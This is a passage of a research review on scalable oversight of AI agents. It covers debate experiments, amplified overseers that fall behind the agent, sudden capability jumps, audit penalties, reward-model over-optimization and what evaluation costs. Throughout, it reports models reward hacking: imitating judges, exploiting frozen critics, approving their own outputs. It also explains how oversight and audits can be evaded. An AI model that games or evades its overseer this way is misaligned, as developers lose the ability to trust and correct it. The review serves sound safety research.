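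The strongest result comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve problems like those in the AIME competition, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The model had learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and was doing this almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

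Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early tests without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. They concluded that training by debate probably leads models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

In a separate test, a critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano had worried about an expert who knows that an argument is wrong but can't show it. The slow improvement may be a milder case of that problem, although the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to sway for the critic to learn from.

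If obfuscated arguments had become common in this experiment, the researchers would have seen the judge's accuracy fall as it accepted more wrong answers, but they would have had to study the debates to find the cause. The set-up also gave such arguments little opportunity, because the judge could often work out the answer itself, and the critic had only one short turn and never had to follow an argument through several layers.

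A cheaper experiment, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*, came closer to showing a critic that could not find the flaw. The researchers imitated training by generating many answers and favouring those the judge liked best. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on some tasks, but strengthening the critic in the same way gave no measurable benefit. The critics could not think in private before writing, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. More thinking time might solve this, but it would not help a debater find the factors of a huge number.

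*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people. It tested 507 non-experts as judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When groups of judges voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improved scores are still far below the 90% that Barnes and Christiano's team had aimed for.

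AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters to win, and each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words, which left little room for a long argument with one hidden flaw.

In the 2025 discussion, Barnes called for experiments that use well-trained, well-informed judges and require very high reliability, not just a small improvement over a baseline. One of the prover-estimator researchers agreed and said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

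Another proposal from that discussion would test the problem more directly. Two debaters who can see a textbook proof argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, and a judge who can't see the proof decides. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step for errors would not expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and the proposer did not know what independent evidence could support that argument.

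## When the agent improves faster than the overseer is updated

An overseer built from copies of the agent has its biggest lead when developers make the copies, because training then keeps changing the agent while the copies stay the same. In the school example, the assistants who help the teacher in June may be copies of the student made the previous September. A dozen of them could probably still judge the student's essays in October, but by June the student may have overtaken them all.

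The refresh lag is how much the agent has improved since developers last updated the overseer. More frequent updates reduce it but cost more. The agent can also get ahead of an overseer made of up-to-date copies of it. It may gain ability during a task, from long reasoning or tools that the copies don't have. It also learns from every training example, while the overseer starts each judgement from the same state.

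### Training against a frozen judge

A simple judge can become unreliable soon after it stops being updated. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), language models learned to solve puzzles such as Sudoku by raising their score from a critic, which predicts whether an attempt will succeed. When the researchers froze the critic, the models learned to exploit it within a few hundred training updates, however good it was at the start.

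The researchers' remedy was to keep training the critic on the agent's own attempts. They tracked how often the critic rated a successful attempt above a failed one in the agent's latest work, and trained it further whenever that rate dropped below 90%. One version of the critic still fell behind on a number puzzle, and the agent's results then got worse. The method also requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which a computer can check for a puzzle but not for a news summary.

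Updating a judge may not help if it learns only from its own labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested a system that both makes images and judges them. The researchers trained the image-maker for five rounds of 2,000 steps, and after each round updated the judge on the latest images, using the judge's own labels. They compared the judge's rankings with those of an outside panel, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each update improved agreement only briefly, and the peak fell with each round, from 0.50 to 0.19. In amplification, fresh evidence has to come from H, the person who combines the copies' reports, or from something H can look up or measure.

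*VeriFine* (2026) describes a system that updates a judge when the judge's scores keep rising even though the agent has stopped improving on a fixed set of tasks. A separate judge, built from careful human annotations, scores the agent on those tasks. To improve the first judge, the system collects outputs from the newest version of the agent, especially those that the first judge scores inconsistently or with low confidence. This method suits tasks where people can write reliable reference answers.

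None of these judges had many copies to help it, so the experiments don't show how long an amplified overseer would last.

### Hubinger's smooth-training assumption

Hubinger's plan for catching exploits assumed that training is smooth enough for some earlier version of the agent, once amplified, to oversee the current one. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent from step 10,000 can reliably judge the current agent until step 12,000. Developers then have 2,000 steps to make new copies, and the old overseer can check the new version before its copies take over.

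Full oversight would take too many resources to run at every step. Hubinger suggested training an approximation of it to supply scores between the real checks. Such an approximation is a reward model, which learns to predict an overseer's ratings, and it too stays fixed until someone updates it.

Dai was puzzled that a slower-developing exploit ought to be easier to catch, yet the overseer would have to inspect every version of the agent over that longer period. Hubinger replied that the overseer could use binary search to find the last version for which oversight worked. With 1,024 saved versions, it would check the middle one, continue in the later half if oversight worked for that version and in the earlier half if it didn't, and finish after about ten checks.

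A binary search for the version where oversight stopped working assumes that, after that version, oversight never appears to work again. Suppose it fails for versions 401 to 500, then appears to work from version 501 because the agent has learned to look honest. The search would check version 512, find nothing wrong and move on to later versions, never checking versions 401 to 500.

Dai also doubted the assumption that training is smooth. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future training methods weren't smooth. Dai answered that people can sometimes improve things in a leap, so methods that do the same must be possible, and people or AI systems might invent them. Dai imagined ordinary training with an extra component that recognises where a series of small changes is heading and jumps straight there. An overseer made just before such a jump could be far behind the agent afterwards.

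### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Individual abilities can already appear suddenly under ordinary training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on puzzles that involve programming a factory to sort robots, in a notation the researchers had invented so that no model could have seen it. The model initially failed even with 128 attempts at each puzzle. After a warm-up that rewarded partial success, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% did. Then the model suddenly learned to solve the puzzles, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100%.

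An overseer made from copies of the agent at step 400 would have judged programs that those copies could hardly ever write. This would not have mattered here, because a computer could run the tests, but it would matter for work that only the overseer can judge.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically for training on a mix of shorter and longer tasks. Before the agent can complete the longer tasks properly, its only rewards on them come from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful, but training on the shorter tasks keeps improving skills that the longer ones also need. The paper proves that at each step up in length, the agent gets almost no reward for a long time and then masters the tasks quickly.

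Sudden changes also occur when models learn to predict text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models in five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. In simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The timing differed in each run, so developers could not have scheduled an overseer update for the jump. Larger models jumped earlier on average.

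Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on, from the version after the jump into the version before it. This recovered most of the new ability, so the earlier version had lacked only a small part of what it needed. A capability can therefore be nearly complete before any behavioural test detects it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that testing the behaviour of intermediate versions gives only limited assurance about the final model. An overseer that could examine the agent's internals might get an earlier warning.

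Measurements of overall ability look much smoother. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that success rates follow a predictable S-shaped curve as developers use more computing power. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also fitted smooth curves to the scores of models training on mathematics and code.

An agent's average score can rise almost smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly. Suppose an agent acquires 1,000 skills during training, each in a single jump at a random moment. Each skill raises its average score by a tenth of a percentage point. If developers refresh the overseer 100 times, the copies of the agent that make up the overseer will lack about ten of the agent's skills just before each refresh. The overseer's average score would then be only about one percentage point below the agent's, but one of the ten missing skills might be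 the one it needs to spot an exploit.

Some sudden jumps may also come from how researchers measure ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this argument, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises gradually from 70% to 95%, its success on the whole task jumps from 3% to 60%. Developers who tracked the individual steps could have predicted this. But Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability of a single correct answer, and it still jumped. And if the ten steps disable an alarm, the agent has become about 20 times as likely to succeed, even though its accuracy on each step rose gradually.

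Progress from one released model to the next has been fairly steady. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning and completed several very large training runs without producing any very large jumps.

### How long a fourfold lead would last

The pace of releases gives a rough idea of how often an overseer would need updating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability as a time horizon. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it is predicted to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon of public models now doubles about every 3.6 months.

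Suppose the length of task the agent can handle doubles every 3.6 months, and a team of copies can handle tasks four times as long as one copy can. After t months without an update to the overseer, the agent can handle tasks 2^(t/3.6) times as long as each copy in the overseer can.

| Months since the last refresh | Agent's horizon compared with one old copy | Overseer with fourfold amplification |
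|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | ahead |
| 6 | 3.2 times | ahead |
| 7.2 | 4 times | level |
| 9 | 5.7 times | behind |
| 12 | 10.1 times | behind |

The overseer would keep its lead if it were updated every six months, but not if it were updated every nine. If the team had only the 10% advantage that Christiano and colleagues hoped would be enough, the lead would last about two weeks.

A refresh schedule that was once safe can also become too slow. Greenblatt put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A fourfold lead lasts two doublings, which is about 420 days at the historical rate, 270 at the 2025 rate, and 220 at the current rate.

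METR's figure compares released models, not stages of one training run. It applies best when a developer uses its previous model to judge the next one in training. Within a single run, the agent might improve much faster or slower, and unevenly.

The pace of improvement varies from one release to the next. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Their estimated time horizons on software tasks were about 5 and 12 hours, a 2.4-fold increase, whereas steady doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a 1.6-fold increase. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

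ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would not change which schedule works, since the agent would be 2.9 to 3.6 times ahead of one old copy after six months and 4.8 to 6.9 times ahead after nine.

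Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for a fixed multiplier, because to handle tasks four times as long as one copy can, a team may need a much bigger advantage at some task lengths than at others.

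The agent may also improve more slowly on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with data from AI companies on their own projects. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times the task length that AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

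Slower progress would give developers more time between refreshes, but the overseer's copies may improve more slowly at judging work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's results on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a computer can check the answers. If this training improves an agent's work faster than it improves the copies' judgement of that work, refreshing the copies won't fully restore the overseer's lead.

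### Gains during the task itself

An agent that can reason at length is much stronger than the same agent answering at once. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of test questions to measure what models can do without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and horizons without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Cotra reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could reason and act at length. That is 240 times as long, though the ratio is very rough because the models and tasks are different. Even the bottom of Cotra's range is about 100 times three minutes.

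In iterated amplification, the agent is fast and the overseer is slow. These roles are reversed if the agent works on a report for an hour while each copy of it in the overseer gives a quick opinion. The copies may then be far weaker than the agent, even though they come from the same version. To keep the overseer stronger than the agent, developers have to give the copies comparable time and tools.

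Users can also give an agent more time than it had in training, such as a week when the overseer only judged work that took up to an hour. How much the extra time helps depends on the task. Doubling one copy's time barely raised its score on the task Wang and colleagues tested. A new tool could make much more difference, because it might let the agent do something the overseer never saw in training.

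Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, pressed this point in a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022. Alfour worried that an agent might store information in one part of its surroundings during training and find a better place for it after deployment. People might not notice the change, and neither might the agent. The agent's stored notes and its network could together form a larger system that nobody had evaluated.

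Christiano thought the system of the time was easier to oversee, because language models could keep long-term information only by reading and writing text, which people can supervise. He also described how an overseer could handle tools. For example, the agent proposes using a calculator, and the overseer rates the proposal before anyone knows the result. If the agent goes ahead, both see the result and can change their beliefs. The agent then gains no private knowledge from the tool, though the overseer still has to understand what the result means.

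### What the agent learns from every example

The agent also retains information from all its past training examples, and each new rating adds a little more, while the overseer starts every judgement with the same knowledge. Dai suggested that this might explain why informed oversight is difficult, and proposed letting the overseer look at the past training data.

Christiano replied that an overseer with this kind of memory might still not use it as well as the agent does. Training adjusts the agent over a huge number of examples until it behaves well, which gives it many ways of reasoning about the world. An overseer that searches the same examples for patterns follows a definite procedure, with no guarantee of finding everything that training found. He thought that access to the data meant informed oversight was not obviously impossible, but that it did not solve the problem.

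The amount of data is part of the difficulty. Sun and colleagues' standard set-up used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles in every training step, so the 450 steps before the model's breakthrough would have produced about 346,000 attempts. Training could use each attempt to adjust the agent slightly, but an overseer would have to find the relevant ones and work out what they had in common.

Fresh copies of the agent solve part of this problem because they contain everything it had learned in training when they were copied. They still lack what it has learned since, and they may be unable to put a learned pattern into words for H.

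### Alfour and Christiano on planners and evaluators

By 2022, Christiano had a design in mind that would remove much of the lag. The planner, which proposes actions, and the supervisor, which helps people judge them, would be two parts of one model. People would rate the planner's proposals with the supervisor's help, and also rate how accurately the supervisor answered questions about what a plan would do. Both parts would learn from the same experience. Christiano explained that training would shape the model's internal workings to serve both parts at once. Alfour had at first pictured developers adding the supervisor to a finished planner and updating the supervisor regularly to keep the gap small.

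Alfour doubted that the supervisor's judgement would carry over to new kinds of plan. In Alfour's example, the supervisor and the people it helps become good at judging plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day or even a week. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. It recommends a plan whose bad effects come much later, and the supervisor approves it.

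Christiano objected that the example skipped the important part, which was how the planner gained its new ability. The planner could not have learned to plan years ahead by carrying out plans that took years. It might have learned by deduction, or by extending methods that worked over shorter periods, and the supervisor could learn the same way. He asked for one specific mechanism that would improve the planner without improving the supervisor.

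Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for teaching techniques and try nine that fail before finding one that works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same trials and could use the new technique to understand the planner's proposals. Alfour also thought that people were bad at predicting when a model would suddenly start representing information in a new way. Christiano replied that researchers can study such changes in weaker models if they happen often, and that if a change happens only once, someone has to explain why it would come at just the wrong moment.

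METR's results on judgement suggest one mechanism of the kind Christiano asked for. A planner can practise on problems that a computer can mark, while the supervisor has to learn from human ratings, which are slower to collect and less reliable. The supervisor might then improve more slowly than the planner, even though they share a model. METR did not test a design like Christiano's, so its results only make this plausible.

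Christiano had a reason to expect the supervisor to use what the planner knew. Training could always make the supervisor report the planner's beliefs, so it would settle on other answers only if they earned better ratings. But people give the ratings, and they may prefer a wrong answer. He said his own research focused on cases where the planner understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

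Putting both roles in one model also creates a new risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model marked its own answers and was rewarded in training according to those marks. By step 400, its score on a test of following instructions had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the marks it gave itself rose. The model had learned to approve everything, which was easier than writing better answers. Christiano's supervisor would have human ratings to correct it, and this model had none, so the experiment is mainly a warning about what happens if those ratings become too rare.

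Near the end of their discussion, Alfour said he expected AI systems to build tools and successors that would change the systems' goals, much as writing and markets had changed people, but far faster. Christiano replied that faster AI would speed up work on solutions as well as the problem. He argued that to expect disaster, someone would have to show that AI systems would change quickly in ways they were trying to avoid, without getting equally good at preventing those changes. Alfour agreed that he needed to defend this claim, but they had little time left and moved on.

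## What it costs to keep the evaluator stronger than the agent

Developers can keep an overseer stronger than the agent by refreshing its copies more often, adding more of them, or giving each one more time. All of these use computing power that could otherwise go to the agent. If this costs too much, developers will weaken the overseer or use it less.

### How fast a question tree grows

Suppose an overseer sends a question to five copies of the agent, each copy sends subquestions to five more, and each of those sends subquestions to another five. One judgement then takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls to the model, and another level would bring the total to 781. Averaging several verdicts to reduce random variation multiplies the number of calls again. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge about every output eight times, which would turn 156 calls into 1,248.

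Distillation keeps the tree shallow. H consults only one layer of trained copies, so a judgement with five copies takes about six calls. But this relies on training to preserve what the tree could do. Developers who want the overseer to have a wider margin over the agent, or who distrust the copies' quick answers, have to let the copies consult copies of their own.

### How often the overseer can afford to judge

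Dai asked why Christiano's scheme, with its expensive overseer, would not be at a disadvantage to developers who score outputs much more cheaply. Christiano answered that the cost is acceptable if training needs few enough judgements. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the agent being trained has to be consulted less than a tenth as often as the agent runs.

Suppose one judgement takes c times as much compute as one agent output, and the overseer judges a fraction f of the outputs. Running the agent and the overseer together then takes 1 + c × f times as much compute as running the agent alone.

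| Share of outputs judged | Overseer costing 10 outputs | Overseer costing 156 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 times | 157 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 16.6 times |
| 5% | 1.5 times | 8.8 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.1% | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |

These figures leave out the computing power used to update the agent, so they slightly overstate the relative increase from adding an overseer. According to *SortedRL* (2026), writing the agent's answers can take 70% of the computing power for training when answers run to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). At that share, an overseer that judges every answer, using ten times the computing power needed to write it, would make training take about 8 times as much computing power, not 11.

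The rule only helps if an agent can learn from so few ratings. Christiano hoped it could do so through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on many tasks but the overseer rates only some of them. Simpler measures would serve as hints on the rest. A precedent was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and a model that learned to predict their preferences supplied the reward.

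### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Random audits save most of the overseer's computing power, but the penalty for a detected exploit must be larger if audits fail to detect some of the exploits they examine.

Let p be the audit rate and d the chance that an audit detects the exploit, so that the agent is caught with probability q = p × d. An exploit earns a reward g if it goes unnoticed and a penalty P if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

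(1 − q) × g − q × P

which is negative only if P is greater than g × (1 − q) / q. With a gain of 1, an audit rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, q is 0.009 and the penalty has to exceed 0.991 / 0.009, or about 110. If audits detect only one exploit in ten, it has to exceed 999. If they never detect it, q is zero and the exploit earns its full reward of 1 whatever the penalty. Training would then move the agent away from exploits that copies can recognise and towards those that they can't.

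Auditing 1% of outputs with a 156-call tree makes training about 2.6 times as expensive as it would be without audits. Developers who could afford only 1.5 times the cost of unaudited training would have to audit about one output in 310 and raise the penalty to about 350. Some proposals save more by auditing only actions that could be catastrophic.

Common training methods may also cancel the penalty. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular kind of reinforcement learning, the agent writes several answers to the same question, and the method rescales their rewards by how much they vary within the group. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) noticed in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that this rescaling had cancelled a bonus in their own training. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group, and the rescaling halved those rewards.

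The size of a penalty can disappear in the same way. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is an exploit, and the other seven earn 0. If the exploit goes unnoticed and earns 1, its rescaled reward is +2.65. If the overseer catches it, the rescaled reward is −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 110. Since the exploit goes unnoticed 991 times in 1,000, training strengthens it. Developers could turn off the rescaling, but a rare reward of −110 among rewards of 0 and 1 would make training much less stable.

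Heavy penalties also have side effects on an honest agent. Saunders, who proposed scaling the penalty to the chance of detection, pointed out in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* that the agent may not know whether an action is forbidden. An agent asked to write an original essay might choose an obscure blog post over Shakespeare as its subject, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it could repeat one by accident. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect. The reward therefore trains the agent to minimise its chance of being caught, whereas Saunders wanted it to minimise the chance that it was doing something forbidden.

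### A cheap stand-in for the overseer

Developers can also train a reward model on the overseer's ratings and let it score every output. If the overseer rates 1% of outputs at ten times the cost of producing each one, and the reward model scores every output at a tenth of that production cost, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 times the cost of running the agent alone.

*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims by asking questions about them, gives one measurement of the computation saved by using smaller judges. A training run took 240 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) with a judge of 32 billion parameters. It took 48 when eight tiny models, with about 3.2 billion parameters in total, replaced that judge. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on the kind of data used in training, and by about one percentage point on two other tests.

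Training the tiny judge took another 24 GPU-hours. The researchers treated this as a one-time step, so ten runs would take 504 GPU-hours instead of 2,400. In iterated amplification, the overseer changes every round and the reward model has to change with it. Repeating the 24 hours of training each round would bring ten rounds to 720 GPU-hours, still 70% less than 2,400.

The drawback is that the reward model is weaker than the overseer it imitates. Raychev and colleagues trained small models to reproduce a 32-billion-parameter judge's preferences between pairs of short stories. A 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the judge on 83% of pairs, up from 60% before training. An agent trained against this model therefore has an evaluator that is wrong, by the large judge's standard, about one time in six. The safety argument is that the overseer is stronger than the agent, but during most of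 training the reward model evaluates the agent instead.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher score from the evaluator still means better outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human overseer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

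They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores change the language model itself. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold score R followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

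Here α is roughly how much real improvement each unit of distance brings at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, quality peaks at a distance of 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain disappears at a distance of 4, which corresponds to the best of about 24 million, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the model's ordinary ones. For reinforcement learning, the formula gives a peak at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e (about 2.72) times that distance.

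Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held at 60,000. One reason quality falls is that a reward model learns rules that stop working outside its training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger reward models could be optimized against further before the true reward began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α, the initial rate at which the true reward improves, stayed about the same for every reward model size, while β, which measures how quickly that improvement declines, fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More ratings also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

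The size of the agent mattered much less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues trained agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. The larger agent improved less because it started out better, but both reached their best quality at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between predicted and real quality was nearly the same. This is encouraging for small evaluators, but they tested only two agent sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could.

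Their formula also implies that using k reward models in turn, each for an equal interval, raises the final quality by β × d × log k compared with using one, if the constants stay the same. Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from 50 to 100, but requires one additional reward model instead of 50. Gao and colleagues expected this relationship to fail once the intervals became very short.

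Additional ratings also help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the improvement cannot exceed roughly σ × √(2 × min(K, log M)), leaving out a factor for how far ratings carry over from one question to another. K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons the overseer has made, and σ is how much the quality of answers varies. In their tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted dependence on M closely fitted the results from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

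If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), those 500 times as many comparisons would raise its ceiling by only about 40%. An overseer that makes few judgements therefore loses relatively little. But the law also limits how hard developers can optimize, because for each extra unit of K the overseer has to make about 2.7 times as many comparisons, or the extra optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

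### How large the evaluator has to be

In recent experiments, larger evaluators have generally trained better agents. Raychev and colleagues trained agents to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They rated the agents with Elo scores, based on head-to-head comparisons decided by a 32-billion-parameter judge. An agent with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 when trained with a judge its own size, 1,549 with one twice as large and 1,719 with one three and a half times as large.

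The highest peak rating, 1,736, went to an agent with 8 billion parameters trained with a judge half its size, so an agent can improve a lot under a smaller evaluator. But every rating in this comparison came from a judge that the small judges were trained to imitate. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from agents trained with two kinds of small judge, and it preferred the story from the agent with the supposedly better kind in only 42 pairs.

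Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether an evaluator's lead over the agent matters, or only how good the evaluator is. Small agents trained on school mathematics with judges that could see a solution but not the correct answer. Most judges were between one and 16 times as large as the agent. Judges accepted more answers as training went on, but none of the 12 combinations of agent and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger agent's accuracy by 5.4 points.

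Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool. Against an agent with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen judges rose from 45% to 99% for the judge with 1.5 billion parameters, from 27% to 86% for the one with 3 billion, and from 16% to 47% for the one with 7 billion. Size alone did not explain the differences between families, because a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76% and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

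A larger size advantage over the agent did not protect a weaker judge. A judge with 3 billion parameters, 6.3 times the size of its agent, was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge with 7 billion parameters that was 4.9 times the size of a larger agent. Wang tested too few combinations to rule out an effect of the size advantage, and only one of them paired an agent with a smaller judge.

Even the best judge missed simple mistakes. In one solution, an agent worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge with 7 billion parameters, nearly five times the agent's size, accepted the answer. An amplified overseer should catch this sort of error by dividing up the work, since it could assign a copy to check the addition.

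Extra checking can partly make up for a smaller judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, but that another round of debate compensated for this. The extra round also uses computing power, so it shifts computation from the judge to the debaters.

The benefit of a larger evaluator may also level off. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to search a network of linked information, using a language model to score the paths it found. Reducing the evaluator from 24 billion parameters to 8 billion made the agent worse than an existing method, while increasing it to 128 billion barely helped. The smallest evaluator also gave the most generous scores, which the paper suggests might let the agent exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

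### Evaluators that reason first

Letting an evaluator reason before it gives a verdict takes more compute and usually makes it more accurate. But Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge does not always train a better agent. At every size, their reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often than judges that answered at once did. Yet the judges that answered at once trained the better agent in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 Elo points at the peak.

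Among versions of one reasoning judge saved at several stages of training, the one that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better agent than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges had learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them. A high score from the large judge also didn't always mean good writing. In one case, 94% of the best agent's stories began with the same line.

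Other evidence favours judges that reason. Wang summarises a 2026 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which agents easily exploited judges that did not reason. Agents trained with reasoning judges were rated highly by a stronger judge, but partly because they wrote outputs that tricked it.

A large evaluator takes less compute if it gives a score without generating any text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes one with 27 billion parameters. Training with this evaluator raised the score of a mathematics model with 1.7 billion parameters by 4 to 7 points. The researchers ran the experiment once and could not rule out that much of the gain came from a strong evaluator teaching a weak model.

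### How much of training goes to evaluation

In ordinary training, generating the agent's answers often takes the most compute, but evaluation can take more. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a search agent with a large AI judge that ran on its own GPU. *JURY-RL* (2026) trained a mathematics model by having the model's attempts vote on an answer and checking that answer with Lean, and compared this method with using an AI judge. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learned to suggest ideas for solving a problem, and its reward depended on how well another model did with those ideas.

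| Work | How it evaluates | Share spent on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents* | AI judge with 117 billion parameters | About 40% of GPU-hours |
| *JURY-RL*, AI judge | AI judge with 72 billion parameters | 80 of 180 seconds per step (44%) |
| *JURY-RL*, Lean | Formal proofs | 200 of 300 seconds per step (67%) |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | 1,024 trial answers and 1,024 judge calls per problem | About 94% of each step |

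The figure for the search agent comes from comparing 11.7 hours on five chips with 8.8 hours on four, which is 66% more chip-hours. The figure for the AI judge in the mathematics work is based on the assumption that the rest of the step took 100 seconds, as it did with Lean.

The last row is closest to an amplified overseer, because evaluating one idea takes many calls to other models. Evaluation took about 385 seconds per step, about 21 times the 18 seconds the model spent writing the ideas. The researchers accepted this because training happens once and the finished model takes little compute to run.

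### What competition does to the ratio

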